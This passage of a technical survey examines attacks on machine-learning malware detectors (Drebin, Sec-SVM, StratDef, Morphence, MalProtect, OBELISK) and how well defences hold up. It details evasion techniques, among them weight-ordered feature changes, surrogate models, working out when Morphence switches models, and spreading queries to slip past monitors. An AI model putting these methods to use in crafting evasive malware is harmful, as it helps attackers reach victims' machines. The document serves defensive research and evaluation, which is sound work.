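Drebin's score is a weighted sum, so an attacker who has the weights, or estimates of them, can sort the features by absolute weight and work down the list. The attacker adds any feature with a negative weight that the app lacks, and removes any feature with a positive weight that the app contains, unless it is in the manifest. The attacker stops at the permitted number of changes.

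Suppose a malicious file scores +2.0 and lacks a feature with a weight of −2.5. Adding that one feature brings the score to −0.5, and Drebin labels the file benign.

Now suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, in which this feature ranks behind two others whose true weights are each −0.3. The attacker adds those two first, which lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.7 and then to 1.4. Adding this feature third lowers it to −1.1. The attacker therefore needs three changes instead of one, and a test that allowed only two would count the file as detected.

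With the true weights, the search lowers the score as far as possible for a given number of changes. Unlike most attacks on learned detectors, it is exact, because the model is linear and its features are yes-or-no. Detection under perfect knowledge is therefore a lower bound for any attacker limited to the same changes to the vector.

### How Sec-SVM bounds the weights

The single change worked because one feature carried so much weight. Sec-SVM is still a weighted sum, but its training puts a limit on every weight. It looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

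½ w · w + C × Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to

lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit, for every feature k

Here yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malware and −1 if it is benign. The max term is zero when an app's score is on the correct side of the threshold and at least one unit from it, and grows as the score moves the wrong way. The term ½ w · w discourages large weights, and C sets the balance between the two terms. Ordinary Drebin trains the same way but without the limits, so it can still produce a few large weights if they reduce errors enough.

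If no weight is larger than B in size, K changes can lower the score by at most K × B. Suppose B is 0.5 and the same file has a score of +2.0. Four additions at −0.5 each bring the score to exactly zero, which still counts as malicious, so the attacker needs five.

Keeping the starting score at +2.0 makes the defence look slightly better than it is. In ordinary Drebin, a single highly suspicious string could produce most of that score. Under a limit of 0.5, the same string contributes at most 0.5, so the file needs several other suspicious strings to reach +2.0. Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity: a model that relies on few features is compact but easy to evade, and making it secure requires many features, some of them redundant. Malware with only one or two suspicious features may then score too low to be detected, even without an attack.

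### Choosing the limits

To set the limits, the researchers needed a number for security. They simulated the perfect-knowledge attack, with both additions and removals, on apps held back from training, and averaged the detection rate over growing numbers of changes:

S = (1/M) × Σ A(m), for m = 1 to M

A(m) is the detection rate at 1% false positives when the attacker may change up to m features in each malicious file, and M is the largest number considered. In an invented example, a detector that catches 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of malware after one, two, three and four changes has an S of 50%, while one that catches 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% has an S of 82.5%.

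This average depends on M. If M were 2, the same two detectors would score 70% and 87.5%, and the gap would shrink from 32.5 points to 17.5. S also doesn't show how the decline is spread, since a detector that catches everything up to the second change and nothing afterwards would score 50% too.

The researchers then chose the limits that gave the highest value of

A + λS

where A is the detection rate without an attack and λ is 0.01. That is a very small weight. S can never exceed 100%, so it adds at most one percentage point to the total, and no gain in security, however large, could justify losing more than one point of ordinary detection. If the first invented detector caught 96% of unaltered malware and the second 94%, the first would win by 96.5 to 94.8. Sec-SVM is thus the result of asking for security at almost no cost, and a developer willing to pay more might have chosen tighter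 limits.

### The tests and their results

The main collection held 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the researchers drew 60,000 apps at random, used 30,000 to train the detectors and gave the other 30,000 to the attacker for mimicry and surrogates. They tested on the remaining apps and averaged the results of the ten runs. The 10,000 features they kept were the same in every run.

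This makes the limited-knowledge attacker rather strong. It has as many apps as the defender, from the same source, and uses the same features and algorithm, so its surrogate is better than most real attackers would have.

The obfuscated malware came from a second collection of about 1,500 samples. Applying seven obfuscation techniques or combinations of techniques to these samples produced about 10,500 files. Some of the original samples were also in the main collection, so the detectors may have been trained on unobfuscated copies of the malware they were later tested on.

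The researchers compared ordinary Drebin and Sec-SVM with an older defence, MCS-SVM, which averages 50 linear models trained on random subsets of the apps and features. Without an attack, MCS-SVM did best, catching over 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Ordinary Drebin and Sec-SVM were only slightly behind. Obfuscation never reduced detection below 90%. Encrypting whole classes reduced detection the most because it hid many API calls, but the manifest stayed readable.

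Perfect knowledge made far more difference. Two changes per file cut ordinary Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. Sec-SVM also declined more slowly than the other detectors against the limited-knowledge attacker. They still list its "unsatisfying performance" against both attackers as a limitation. They suggest retraining often and varying the sources of training data so that attackers can't learn enough about the model, but this makes part of the protection depend on secrecy again.

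The largest weight was about 2.5 in ordinary Drebin, 1 in MCS-SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Judging by these weights alone, Sec-SVM should require about five times as many changes as ordinary Drebin. The limits on its negative weights may explain some of the difference. The researchers tried limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both positive and negative weights, and report that the tuning allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a benign app. If the larger limit was 0.5, the smaller one must have been 0.1. An attacker who could only add features to the invented file would then need 21 additions instead of five.

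The features the attack changed fit this explanation. Against ordinary Drebin, the attack most often added a call that fetches the text of an SMS message. The model had learned to treat this call as a sign of a benign app, even though it sounds suspicious. Against Sec-SVM, the attack mostly removed features, especially a call that reads the name of the phone's network operator, which 46% of the malware contained. Sec-SVM should therefore look much stronger in a test whose attacker can only add features.

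### Why extensive mimicry defeats any model

Mimicry was less effective than the attacks that used a model, but after many changes it made the malware's vectors very similar to those of benign apps, even without removing anything from the manifest. The perfect-knowledge attack produced vectors that were less like benign ones because it chooses its changes using the weights of one particular model instead of imitating real apps.

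If the imitation is good enough, no way of training the model can help. Suppose the altered malware z′ has exactly the same features as a benign app g. Then Φ(z′) = Φ(g), where Φ is the feature extraction step, and so

f(Φ(z′)) = f(Φ(g))

whatever f is. A linear model, a neural network and Sec-SVM would all have to flag both apps or neither. If an attacker could make all malware match the full range of benign apps in this way, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps would catch 1% of the malware.

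The weakness is in the features, which leave out whatever still distinguishes the two apps, such as what they do when they run. The researchers also tested a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, to see whether features that an attacker can't remove would limit mimicry. Relying on these features made it detect significantly less malware than the others, even before any attack began.

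Demontis and colleagues still thought Sec-SVM was useful, because they expected so many changes to break a real app or leave traces. Sec-SVM depends on that expectation, since forcing an attacker to make fifteen changes instead of two helps only if fifteen are much harder to make. They could not check this with tests on vectors.

### Later tests with real apps

Pierazzi and colleagues ran the first large test of this on real apps, using the attack described earlier that copies code from benign apps. Every app their tool could process evaded both detectors, but that success rate counts only malware that the detector had caught before the attack altered it. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, ordinary Drebin had caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM 4,108 (69%), so almost a third of the malware evaded Sec-SVM without any alteration.

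The loss was much greater than in 2017, probably in part because Pierazzi and colleagues limited each weight to 0.25. They chose that limit so that AUC, a measure of how well scores separate malware from benign apps across all thresholds, would fall by no more than 2%. Evidently, a small loss in AUC can accompany a large loss at the threshold in use. However, they did not set both detectors to the same false positive rate, so part of the gap may be due to Sec-SVM flagging fewer apps overall, both malicious and benign.

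When Scano and colleagues reran the attack in 2026, they found that the original evidence that working malware could evade Sec-SVM was weaker than it had seemed. The attack built only 4 of 100 altered apps for ordinary Drebin and none for Sec-SVM, because the disguised conditions conflicted with the transplanting tool. After they repaired this, the attack evaded both detectors every time, but none of the 50 apps they ran got through startup. A second repair fixed the startup failures, and 32 of the 50 apps then kept their original behaviour according to the paper's table (its text gives 38).

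Their own attack, DroidBreaker, supplied better evidence. Four of the researchers had also worked on the 2017 study. DroidBreaker makes small, separate edits, adding or hiding one component at a time where possible, and records beforehand which features each edit affects. If t lists the edits and the matrix E holds their effects (+1 where an edit adds a feature, −1 where it hides one), the new vector is

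x′ = x + E t

with any value above 1 cut back to 1. From E the attack can see when side effects would cancel out an edit, and choose a different one. For Drebin, matching strings was enough to work out the matrix, although earlier researchers had thought such effects generally impossible to calculate in advance.

With perfect knowledge, DroidBreaker got all 100 test apps past both detectors. It needed no more feature changes than an attack on the vectors alone.

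| Test | Ordinary Drebin | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues, vectors only: changes that cut detection to 60% | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Scano and colleagues, small edits: average features changed per app | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Scano and colleagues, repaired transplanting attack: average features changed per app | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The datasets and measures differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. The 2017 study seems to have been about right that a precise attacker needs several times as many changes against Sec-SVM, but it was wrong to expect this to hinder attackers much. A program that edits apps automatically can make six small changes almost as easily as one, and DroidBreaker increased the size of the apps by only 0.17% on average. For the transplanting attack, even the number of changes is nearly the same.

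Sec-SVM did not visibly protect against an attacker who knew nothing about the model but could see its scores. On one dataset, DroidBreaker got 94% of malware past ordinary Drebin and 96% past Sec-SVM within ten queries per app. Scano and colleagues estimate 86% and 88% after allowing for apps that no longer worked. This attacker could make up to 300 changes per app, so a defence that requires a few more changes for evasion had little chance of helping.

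Sec-SVM looks somewhat better in the results of a 2025 contest, ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. Participants trained their detectors on a common dataset of apps from 2017 to 2019, tested them on malware from 2020 to 2022 using the organisers' evaluation code, and submitted the results. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report these results in *DeepTrust*, including those of their own winning detector, which passes each app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks. All the detectors in the table wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign apps.

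| Malware detected | Ordinary Drebin | Sec-SVM | C-PCT | DeepTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3% | 75.4% | 59.6% | 78.3% |
| Vectors, up to 25 changes | 0.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 43.3% |
| Vectors, up to 50 changes | 0.1% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 33.8% |
| Vectors, up to 100 changes | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| Real apps, up to 100 feature changes | 3.8% | 11.7% | 35.8% | 77.7% |

The attacker who changed vectors knew the features and could query the detector for scores without limit. The attacker who changed real apps knew neither the model nor its features, so the higher detection rates in the last row reflect both this attacker's weaker knowledge and the difficulty of editing apps. DeepTrust's developers had not entered it in that part of the contest, so its last figure comes from their own test.

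Sec-SVM beat ordinary Drebin in every attack, but it still missed most of the altered malware. It also did poorly when Rashid and Such compared it with StratDef. Its standing in the contest depends heavily on the test. C-PCT, a method for updating a neural network as new apps arrive, did worse than Sec-SVM against every attack on vectors, but caught three times as much malware as Sec-SVM did when the attacker had to change real apps. C-PCT also misses two in five malicious apps when nobody is trying to evade it, which a buyer who chose it over Sec-SVM from the last row alone would not see.

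## Example: defences that switch between models

Sec-SVM applies the same weights to every file, so a change that gets malware past it once will work again. A moving target defence aims to remove this certainty by keeping several models and either switching between them or regenerating them from time to time, so an attacker who has copied one model may face another.

### How StratDef picks a model

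StratDef, the defence for which Rashid and Such devised the attacker profiles described earlier, works in four steps. The defender completes the first three before deploying StratDef.

1. The defender trains many candidate models: neural networks, decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines (SVMs, the kind of linear model that Drebin uses). Some are ordinary, while others already include a defence, such as adversarial training or Sec-SVM's limits on weights.
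2. The defender scores every candidate against each attacker profile at each attack intensity. One version of StratDef then keeps the five best models at each intensity, and another keeps the best model of each type.
3. An optimiser gives each remaining model a probability of answering.
4. When a file arrives, StratDef draws one model at random using these probabilities and returns its verdict. If the defender has no information about the threat, the probabilities are those for the strongest attacker at the highest intensity.

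The score in the second step is

accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate

where F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. False alarms and misses count equally, although a defender can change the formula.

One optimiser ranks the models by score and makes each probability proportional to the rank. With five models, the best answers 5/15 of the time (33.3%) and the worst 1/15 (6.7%). Another optimiser treats the choice as a game. Suppose an attacker can use either of two attacks, with these invented evasion rates:

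| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker picks attack 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender always uses B, attack 2 succeeds 70% of the time. But if A classifies 40% of the files and B classifies the other 60%, attack 1 succeeds 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50% of the time, and so does attack 2. Switching helps here because the two models have different weaknesses. StratDef's game also includes ordinary users, so that the chosen models stay accurate on unaltered files.

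The game can also produce a strategy that uses one model for nearly every input. In one of the published DREBIN strategies, a single adversarially trained decision tree is used 98.6% of the time when at least half of the inputs are adversarial. Rashid and Such acknowledge that an attacker may find such a defence easier to profile.

### StratDef's own tests

As noted earlier, StratDef's best versions scored 52.6% accuracy on DREBIN (the collection of Android apps behind the Drebin detector) and 100% on the Windows dataset SLEIPNIR under the heaviest attack, where every input was malware altered by the strong attacker. On DREBIN, an ordinary neural network scored 7% and an ordinary SVM 2%. Sec-SVM improved on this by only 10 to 15 percentage points. Majority voting among the same models that StratDef used reached at most 30%.

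The closest rivals were single models with a lot of adversarial training, which exceeded 50% on DREBIN and 90% on SLEIPNIR. That is not surprising. If model i answers with probability pᵢ and correctly classifies a share Aᵢ of a fixed set of inputs, StratDef's expected accuracy on that set is

A = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + p₃A₃ + …

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the accuracy of the best model in the mix. Switching helps only against an attacker who chooses an attack to suit the model, as in the invented game. In a test with a fixed set of altered vectors, StratDef can benefit from selecting good models but not from switching between them.

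Rashid and Such also argue that switching makes the defence harder to copy. To test this, they simulated an attacker with zero knowledge who sent StratDef benign and malicious samples, trained a neural network on its predictions, and used that network as a surrogate to prepare altered malware. On DREBIN, the altered malware evaded StratDef 19% of the time at worst and about 16% on average, less than for the other defences. On SLEIPNIR, the rate was below 1%. However, the attacker built only one surrogate, always a neural network, which is a poor way to imitate a defence made of several types of model.

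### A harder test of four defences

The same researchers, Rashid and Such, later gave the attacker better surrogates. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023, revised 2025) compared StratDef with three other moving target defences.

- Morphence makes four variants of a base model by randomly shuffling weights, and adversarially trains three of them. The most confident variant answers each query. After a set number of queries, here 1,000, Morphence generates new variants.
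- DeepMTD makes 20 variants of a neural network and treats a file as adversarial if too few of them agree. It generates new variants when the system is idle.
- MTDeep chooses among five neural networks by solving a game similar to StratDef's.

For comparison, the researchers included three defences that don't switch between models: majority voting, veto voting and an adversarially trained neural network. They also added AndroZoo, a set of Android apps from 2017 and 2018. As before, they altered feature vectors and undid forbidden changes, but did not build working malware.

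The transfer attacker now trained four surrogates of different types, and tried an altered vector on the target only if it had evaded at least three of them. The black-box version knew nothing about the models and trained the surrogates on the target's predictions for at most about 1,500 files. Among vectors that had passed the surrogates, the attack's highest evasion rates were 96.3% on DREBIN, 42.3% on SLEIPNIR and 96.1% on AndroZoo. But on AndroZoo it evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time. Morphence did about as well on SLEIPNIR, with an average evasion rate of around 1% over all the transfer attacks.

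The query attacks gave different results. A buyer who saw only the earlier results might well choose StratDef for Android and Morphence for Windows. The black-box query attacker changed randomly chosen features to imitate benign apps until the target classified the malware as benign or the budget of up to 500 queries ran out. The grey-box attacker had the training data and began with the features most common in benign files.

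| Mean evasion rate over the seven defences | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Grey-box queries | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |

On DREBIN, black-box queries evaded StratDef about 20% of the time. For AndroZoo, the paper shows StratDef's rate only on a graph, but the average of 90.3% across the seven defences implies a minimum. If all seven count equally, their rates add up to 7 × 90.3 = 632.1. The other six can contribute at most 600, so StratDef's rate must be at least 32.1%, which is more than thirty times the rate for the transfer attack.

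Extra knowledge raised the average on two datasets and lowered it on AndroZoo. This may be because the two attackers also differed in capability. According to the paper, the black-box attacker could add and remove features on the Android datasets, while the grey-box attacker only added them. Neither could remove features on SLEIPNIR, where extra knowledge raised the average most. The AndroZoo averages may also contain an error, because the paper's text puts the grey-box attack about 20% ahead on average, but the figures in the table don't support that.

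### Learning from answers instead of data

Knowing the target's training data made transfer attacks more effective against the weaker defences. But against defences that changed their answers more, surrogates trained on the target's answers could work better than surrogates trained on its training data.

A surrogate trained on the real data learns the correct labels, whereas one trained on the target's answers also learns the target's mistakes. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts most malware that contains a certain advertising library. In the training data, those files are labelled malicious, so a surrogate trained on them may learn to ignore the library. The detector labels most of them benign, so a surrogate trained on its answers learns that adding the library helps malware evade detection. The researchers also trained new surrogates on each defence's answers, but used the same set of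 data-trained surrogates against every defence.

Their second explanation is that surrogates trained on more data may have overfitted, learning details of the training files that don't help with other files. To check, they trained surrogates on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. On SLEIPNIR the attack worked best with 25% and got worse with more data. On DREBIN it got worse up to 75% and then recovered. More data usually reduces overfitting, so the first explanation seems better.

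These two attackers can't be ranked by strength, because one had the real training files while the other had the target's answers. An attacker with both could label the training files with those answers and train a model on them.

### Whether the defence really moves

An attack may succeed by luck against a defence that answers at random. Rashid and Such therefore sent each successful vector to the target 100 times and counted how often it passed, which they call the repeat evasion rate. This rate averaged 100% for every defence except StratDef.

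| StratDef's average repeat evasion rate | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer attack | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Black-box query attack | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

On DREBIN, StratDef behaved almost like a single model. On the other two datasets, an attacker who reused a successful file could expect it to pass only about half the time. This is real protection if the attacker has one chance. If the attacker can resubmit the file and has a 53.5% chance each time, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is

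1 − (1 − 0.535)³ ≈ 90%

Someone sending the same file to thousands of computers would still get it onto about half of them, although detections on the rest would give the vendor a copy to study. The query attack also stops at the first "benign" answer, even if most of the models would flag the file. An attacker who kept changing the file until it passed several times in a row could probably raise the repeat rate.

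The researchers used repeated queries to test whether the other defences switched models. DeepMTD and MTDeep gave almost the same answers throughout, because DeepMTD generates new models only when it is idle and MTDeep's optimiser always settled on one model. Both did poorly against every kind of attack, and in some cases the moving target defences were no better than the adversarially trained network. In the revised paper, Rashid and Such advise developers to test whether a defence switches models in practice. They also recommend using models of different types, since having more models didn't reliably make a defence more robust.

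Morphence switches to a new set of models after a set number of queries, but an outsider can work out that limit. Rashid and Such sent one file 10,000 times while the system was quiet. The label changed several times, and the shortest gap between changes was about 1,000 queries, which matched the actual limit. Gaps can be longer than the limit because a new set of models may give the same label as the old one. An attacker who knows the limit can try to finish before the next switch, while the models are fixed. This would be harder on a busy service, because other people's queries also count towards the limit. Rashid and Such suggest making the switches depend on time or chance instead of on user activity alone, and assuming that attackers will discover settings such as the query limit.

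### Why veto voting looks strong

Veto voting labels a file malicious if any of its models does, so an attacker must evade every model with the same file. None of the black-box transfer attacks evaded it on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, black-box query attacks evaded it only about 20% of the time, about the same as for StratDef.

Veto voting's apparent robustness comes partly from flagging more files of every kind. If five models each wrongly flag a different 1% of benign files, veto voting wrongly flags 5%. In the original StratDef tests, veto voting's false positive rate reached 25% on DREBIN. Morphence also had a raised false positive rate in the later evaluation, so part of its apparent robustness may have the same cause. The researchers report these rates but didn't adjust the defences to the same false positive rate before comparing how often attackers evaded them.

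### Monitoring the queries

None of the four moving target defences checks whether someone is sending one version after another of the same file. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, proposed a monitor that does. It stands in front of any detector and keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users together, because an attacker may have many accounts. For each new file, it calculates six scores from four kinds of evidence:

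- how closely the file resembles an earlier query
- how many features it shares with an earlier query
- how many features it contains
- how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it (an autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, which works less well on unfamiliar inputs)

The first score is

S₁ = (a − d) / a

where a is the average number of features by which two training files differ, and d is the number by which the new file differs from the most similar earlier query. If a is 60 and d is 3, the score is 0.95, which suggests that someone is making small changes to a file. An attacker could add dozens of harmless features at a time to increase d. The second score is there to catch this, since malware has to keep the features it needs to work.

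A small model combines the six scores to determine whether an attack is under way. If so, MalProtect returns "malicious" without querying the detector, and the attacker can't easily distinguish this from an ordinary detection.

Rashid and Such tried MalProtect and three monitors based on earlier designs with six defences, including StratDef and Morphence. The table shows average evasion rates for the grey-box query attack.

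| Monitor | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| L₀ (similarity between queries) | 71.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| PRADA (distribution of distances between queries) | 62% | 19.3% | 46.9% |
| Stateful Detection (similarity within one account) | 69.9% | 50.3% | 37.5% |
| MalProtect | 6% | 5% | 13% |

The first and last rows give peak averages, so they are only roughly comparable with the three rows between them, but the gap on DREBIN and AndroZoo is large. MalProtect detected the attack after about two queries on DREBIN and about six on each of the other datasets.

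The score with the most influence on these decisions does not depend on earlier queries. It compares the autoencoder's error on the new file with its largest error on any training file. Much of MalProtect's protection may therefore come from recognising unusual files rather than suspicious sequences of queries, which would also explain how it can react after only two queries.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked. This attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed some in every round, so that the queries would look normal and differ from one another. The evasion rate did not rise significantly and sometimes fell, probably because the attack removed features that had been helping it. They ran this test only on the Android datasets, because features can't be removed in SLEIPNIR.

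This was a mild attack for someone with complete knowledge, who could run the detector and MalProtect on a private computer, as the Cylance researchers did with their target, and submit only the finished file. The real MalProtect would then have no sequence of queries to analyse. An attacker without a copy might spread the queries out over time, because on a service that receives 10,000 files an hour, MalProtect discards each query after an hour. Storing more queries would slow it down, since the time per file grows in proportion to the number stored and already reaches 0.4 to 0.6 seconds with 10,000.

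False alarms are another difficulty for query monitors. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a monitor that looks for similar queries can detect at a given false positive rate. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the unprotected detector. But they filled MalProtect's memory with randomly chosen training samples, which are less alike than the successive versions of an app that an honest developer might submit.

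No attack aimed at MalProtect seems to have appeared since 2023, but newer attacks would test it harder. McFadden and colleagues' attack needed only 3.6 queries per file when the surrogate closely matched the target, so it might often finish before MalProtect reacted. This is a guess, because their seven targets were ordinary classifiers.

Work on Windows malware also gives reason to doubt monitors that rely on similarity alone. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested its attack against fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. The defender's database contained the original version of every altered file, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded at a false positive rate of 1%, and nearly all did at 0.1%.

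Researchers have built image attacks such as OARS specifically to get past query monitors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS could still evade its new monitor, but only by adding so much noise to the images that the attack was no longer useful. The same limit won't necessarily protect a malware monitor, because changes to a program need not be small.

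## Testing a whole detection pipeline

MalProtect and the classifier behind it form a small pipeline, and most antivirus products have more stages. Researchers usually attack a single model taken from such a product, or a similar model, so their results can misrepresent how hard the whole product is to evade. The product may be harder to evade than the model because another stage catches what the model misses, or easier because an earlier stage clears a file before it reaches the model that would have caught it.

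### The stages and their cost in time

Products usually check signatures first, then run a static model, and leave dynamic analysis until last because it is the slowest. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) built such a pipeline from public components, with two static models, and timed each part.

| Stage | Average time per malicious file | Average time per benign file |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.029 seconds | 0.065 seconds |
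| MalConv (reads raw bytes) | 0.009 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.15 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Emulation and a dynamic model | 2.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

The pipeline stops at the first alarm. Malicious files usually triggered one at an early stage, so they took about 0.2 seconds on average. Benign files had to pass every stage and averaged more than six seconds, though times varied widely between files.

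Microsoft says Defender uses small models on the user's computer to classify files within milliseconds. If a file still looks suspicious, Defender can stop it from running and send it to larger models in the cloud, which classify it within seconds. Defender can also run the file in a sandbox.

A correct verdict can come too late to protect the user. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a new ransomware program that reached a Defender user in St Petersburg in October 2017. A cloud model put the probability of malware at 81.6%, but Defender required 90% to block a file, so it let the program run. After a sandbox run, another model raised the probability to 90.7%. Defender blocked the program when a tenth customer downloaded it, 14 minutes after Defender first encountered it, but the first nine customers were already victims. A test that recorded only the final verdict would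 count this as a detection, so a pipeline test should also record when the verdict arrives.

### How other stages change the result

*PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack that adds harmless functions to a Windows program, which changes the pattern of calls between functions. Its best version got 85% to 100% of malware past three research models whose scores were available to the attacker. When the researchers scanned about 5,000 of the altered files with three commercial antivirus products, only 14% to 18% went undetected. The attack leaves nearly all of the original program in place, so the products still had plenty of the original code to recognise. An attacker who tailored files to those products might evade them more often.

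ClamAV, a scanner that relies on signatures, missed 74% of the same files. The paper takes the gap between ClamAV and the commercial products as a measure of the benefit of having several layers. But ClamAV may have missed many of these files before anyone altered them. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) found that about 2,700 public signatures caught 24% of the unaltered malware in one collection and 34% in a later one. ClamAV uses its own signatures, so its rate may differ, but a fair comparison still needs each scanner's detection rate on the unaltered files.

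The SLIFER tests give a cleaner comparison between a single model and the full pipeline. The researchers added content from benign programs to 1,000 malicious files that the decision-tree model had detected, and 388 of them then evaded the model. The full pipeline caught 86% of those 388, leaving about 54. The attack's success rate was therefore 39% against the model alone and about 5% against the pipeline.

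Part of this improvement comes from flagging more files of every kind. On the same collection, the full pipeline wrongly flagged 6.4% of benign files and the decision-tree model only 0.3%. As with veto voting, one alarm from any component is enough to flag a file, so false alarms add up. Raising thresholds can offset this for the learned models but not for signatures, which either match or don't. In the 2025 study, the signatures alone wrongly flagged almost 1% of benign files, which is nearly all that a test at 1% false positives allows.

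Removing the signatures from SLIFER lowered its detection of the altered files from 86% to 71%, while removing dynamic analysis lowered it to 76%. It is surprising that the signatures helped so much, because they describe known malware and the attack was new. This is partly because some of the added content came from benign programs that contained patterns the signatures associate with malware. In the 2025 study, one signature exempted a particular benign program but not fragments of it, so malware carrying those fragments triggered it. Adding more content then raised the detection rate.

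The added content could also disable signatures. To prevent false alarms, some signatures apply only to files below a certain size, and the attack pushed a few malicious files over that limit. A tester who attacked only the static model would see neither effect.

A pipeline also needs a rule for files that a stage can't process. SLIFER labels a file benign if the emulator fails on it and it triggers no alarm. Half of the successful evasions were files of this kind. Labelling them malicious would have raised detection from 86% to 93%, but would also have raised false alarms on the whole collection from 6.4% to 26%.

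### Four attackers against OBELISK

In September 2026, Ponte and colleagues published a test of OBELISK, a complete pipeline, against attackers who knew different parts of it. OBELISK checks a file against 236 signatures and a list of known Windows files, then applies a decision-tree model to the file's EMBER features. If necessary, it emulates the program and passes a record of the program's behaviour to a neural network called Nebula. The researchers discarded every signature that had raised a false alarm on the training files, which largely removed the problem of fixed false positives.

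| What the attacker knows | What the attacker prepares files against |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A public static model |
| The signatures | The signatures and a public static model |
| The static model | OBELISK's own static model |
| The signatures and the static model | Both of these components |

An attacker who knows only the signatures and one who knows only the static model can't be ranked by strength. The attacker who knows "nothing" is fairly well prepared, because the public model is the same type as OBELISK's and uses the same kind of features.

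All four attackers could inject sections copied from benign programs or pad the end of the file with up to 1.5 kilobytes. A search program chose the content by querying a model on the attacker's own computer up to 500 times per file. The attacker then tried the finished file on OBELISK. None of the attackers knew OBELISK's thresholds.

The researchers tested 37 configurations of OBELISK, each set to a false positive rate of about 1%, on 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families. Each attacker had several versions of the attack, and a file counted as evading a configuration if any version went undetected. However, an attacker with only one attempt might not know which version to send.

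The more attackers knew, the larger the share of attacks that got past both their own model and the full system. Knowledge had the clearest effect on the signature stage. In the standard configuration, which has no shortcuts for speed, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by people who didn't know the signatures and about 25% of attacks by people who did. Knowing the static model made little difference to how many attacks the signatures stopped.

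The remaining 25% is probably malware that the signatures already recognised before any attack. The signatures correctly classified about 13% of all test files, and slightly under half of the test files were malware, so they must have recognised a little over a quarter of the malware. The attacks only add content, so they can't remove the patterns that the signatures matched in those files. The other 50 percentage points seem to come from suspicious fragments that the attack added, which an attacker who knows the signatures can leave out.

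The later stages stop some of the attacks that get past the signatures, so these figures are not detection rates for the whole system. The 75% may also overstate the signatures' contribution. One version of the attack, available to all four attackers, used sections from Windows 11 files, which never triggered the signatures. The study counts an attack as failed only if every version fails, so later stages must have stopped the Windows version of many files that the study counts as stopped by the signatures.

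### What filtering for speed costs

The standard configuration emulates every file that the earlier stages don't resolve, including nearly all benign ones. It takes at least four seconds per file on average. To avoid most of this work, the other 36 configurations give the static model two thresholds instead of one. If p is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, then

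- if p ≤ δ, OBELISK labels the file benign and stops
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, it labels the file malicious and stops
- if p lies between the two, it sends the file to the dynamic stage

The researchers tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.03728, in each of three versions. Two of them save training time by leaving out files that an earlier stage would have resolved.

| Version | Thresholds in the static stage | Training data for the static model | Training data for the dynamic model |
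|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 behaviour records |
| OBv1 | Two | All files | All records |
| OBv2 | Two | The 79,319 files that the signature stage did not resolve | All records |
| OBv3 | Two | Same as OBv2 | Records of files that the static model was unsure about: 59,461 at the smallest δ, 3,373 at the largest |

Without an attack, most filtered configurations were about ten times faster than the standard one. OBv3 with the largest δ was the quickest to train and still caught about 96% of malware, with a false positive rate of roughly 1%.

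The standard configuration was the most robust against almost every attacker, and OBv3 was the least robust version. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's p to 0.03, OBELISK with the largest δ labels the file benign without running the dynamic stage. With δ = 0.00316, the file still has to pass that stage. A large δ therefore means the attacker only has to evade the signatures and the static model.

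At δ = 0.0001, even a file that the static model rates 99.9% likely to be malicious goes to the dynamic model, which is less accurate and may classify it as benign. This is probably why the filtered versions were most robust at intermediate values of δ rather than very small ones. On average, OBv3 with δ = 0.00316 detected fewer attacks than the standard configuration, but by less than 10%. With the largest δ, its dynamic model had so little training data that it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

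The attacks also slowed OBELISK down, even when they failed, because altered files are larger and those that get past the first stages without reaching the "benign" threshold need emulation. The researchers plan to study whether someone could deliberately overload the dynamic stage.

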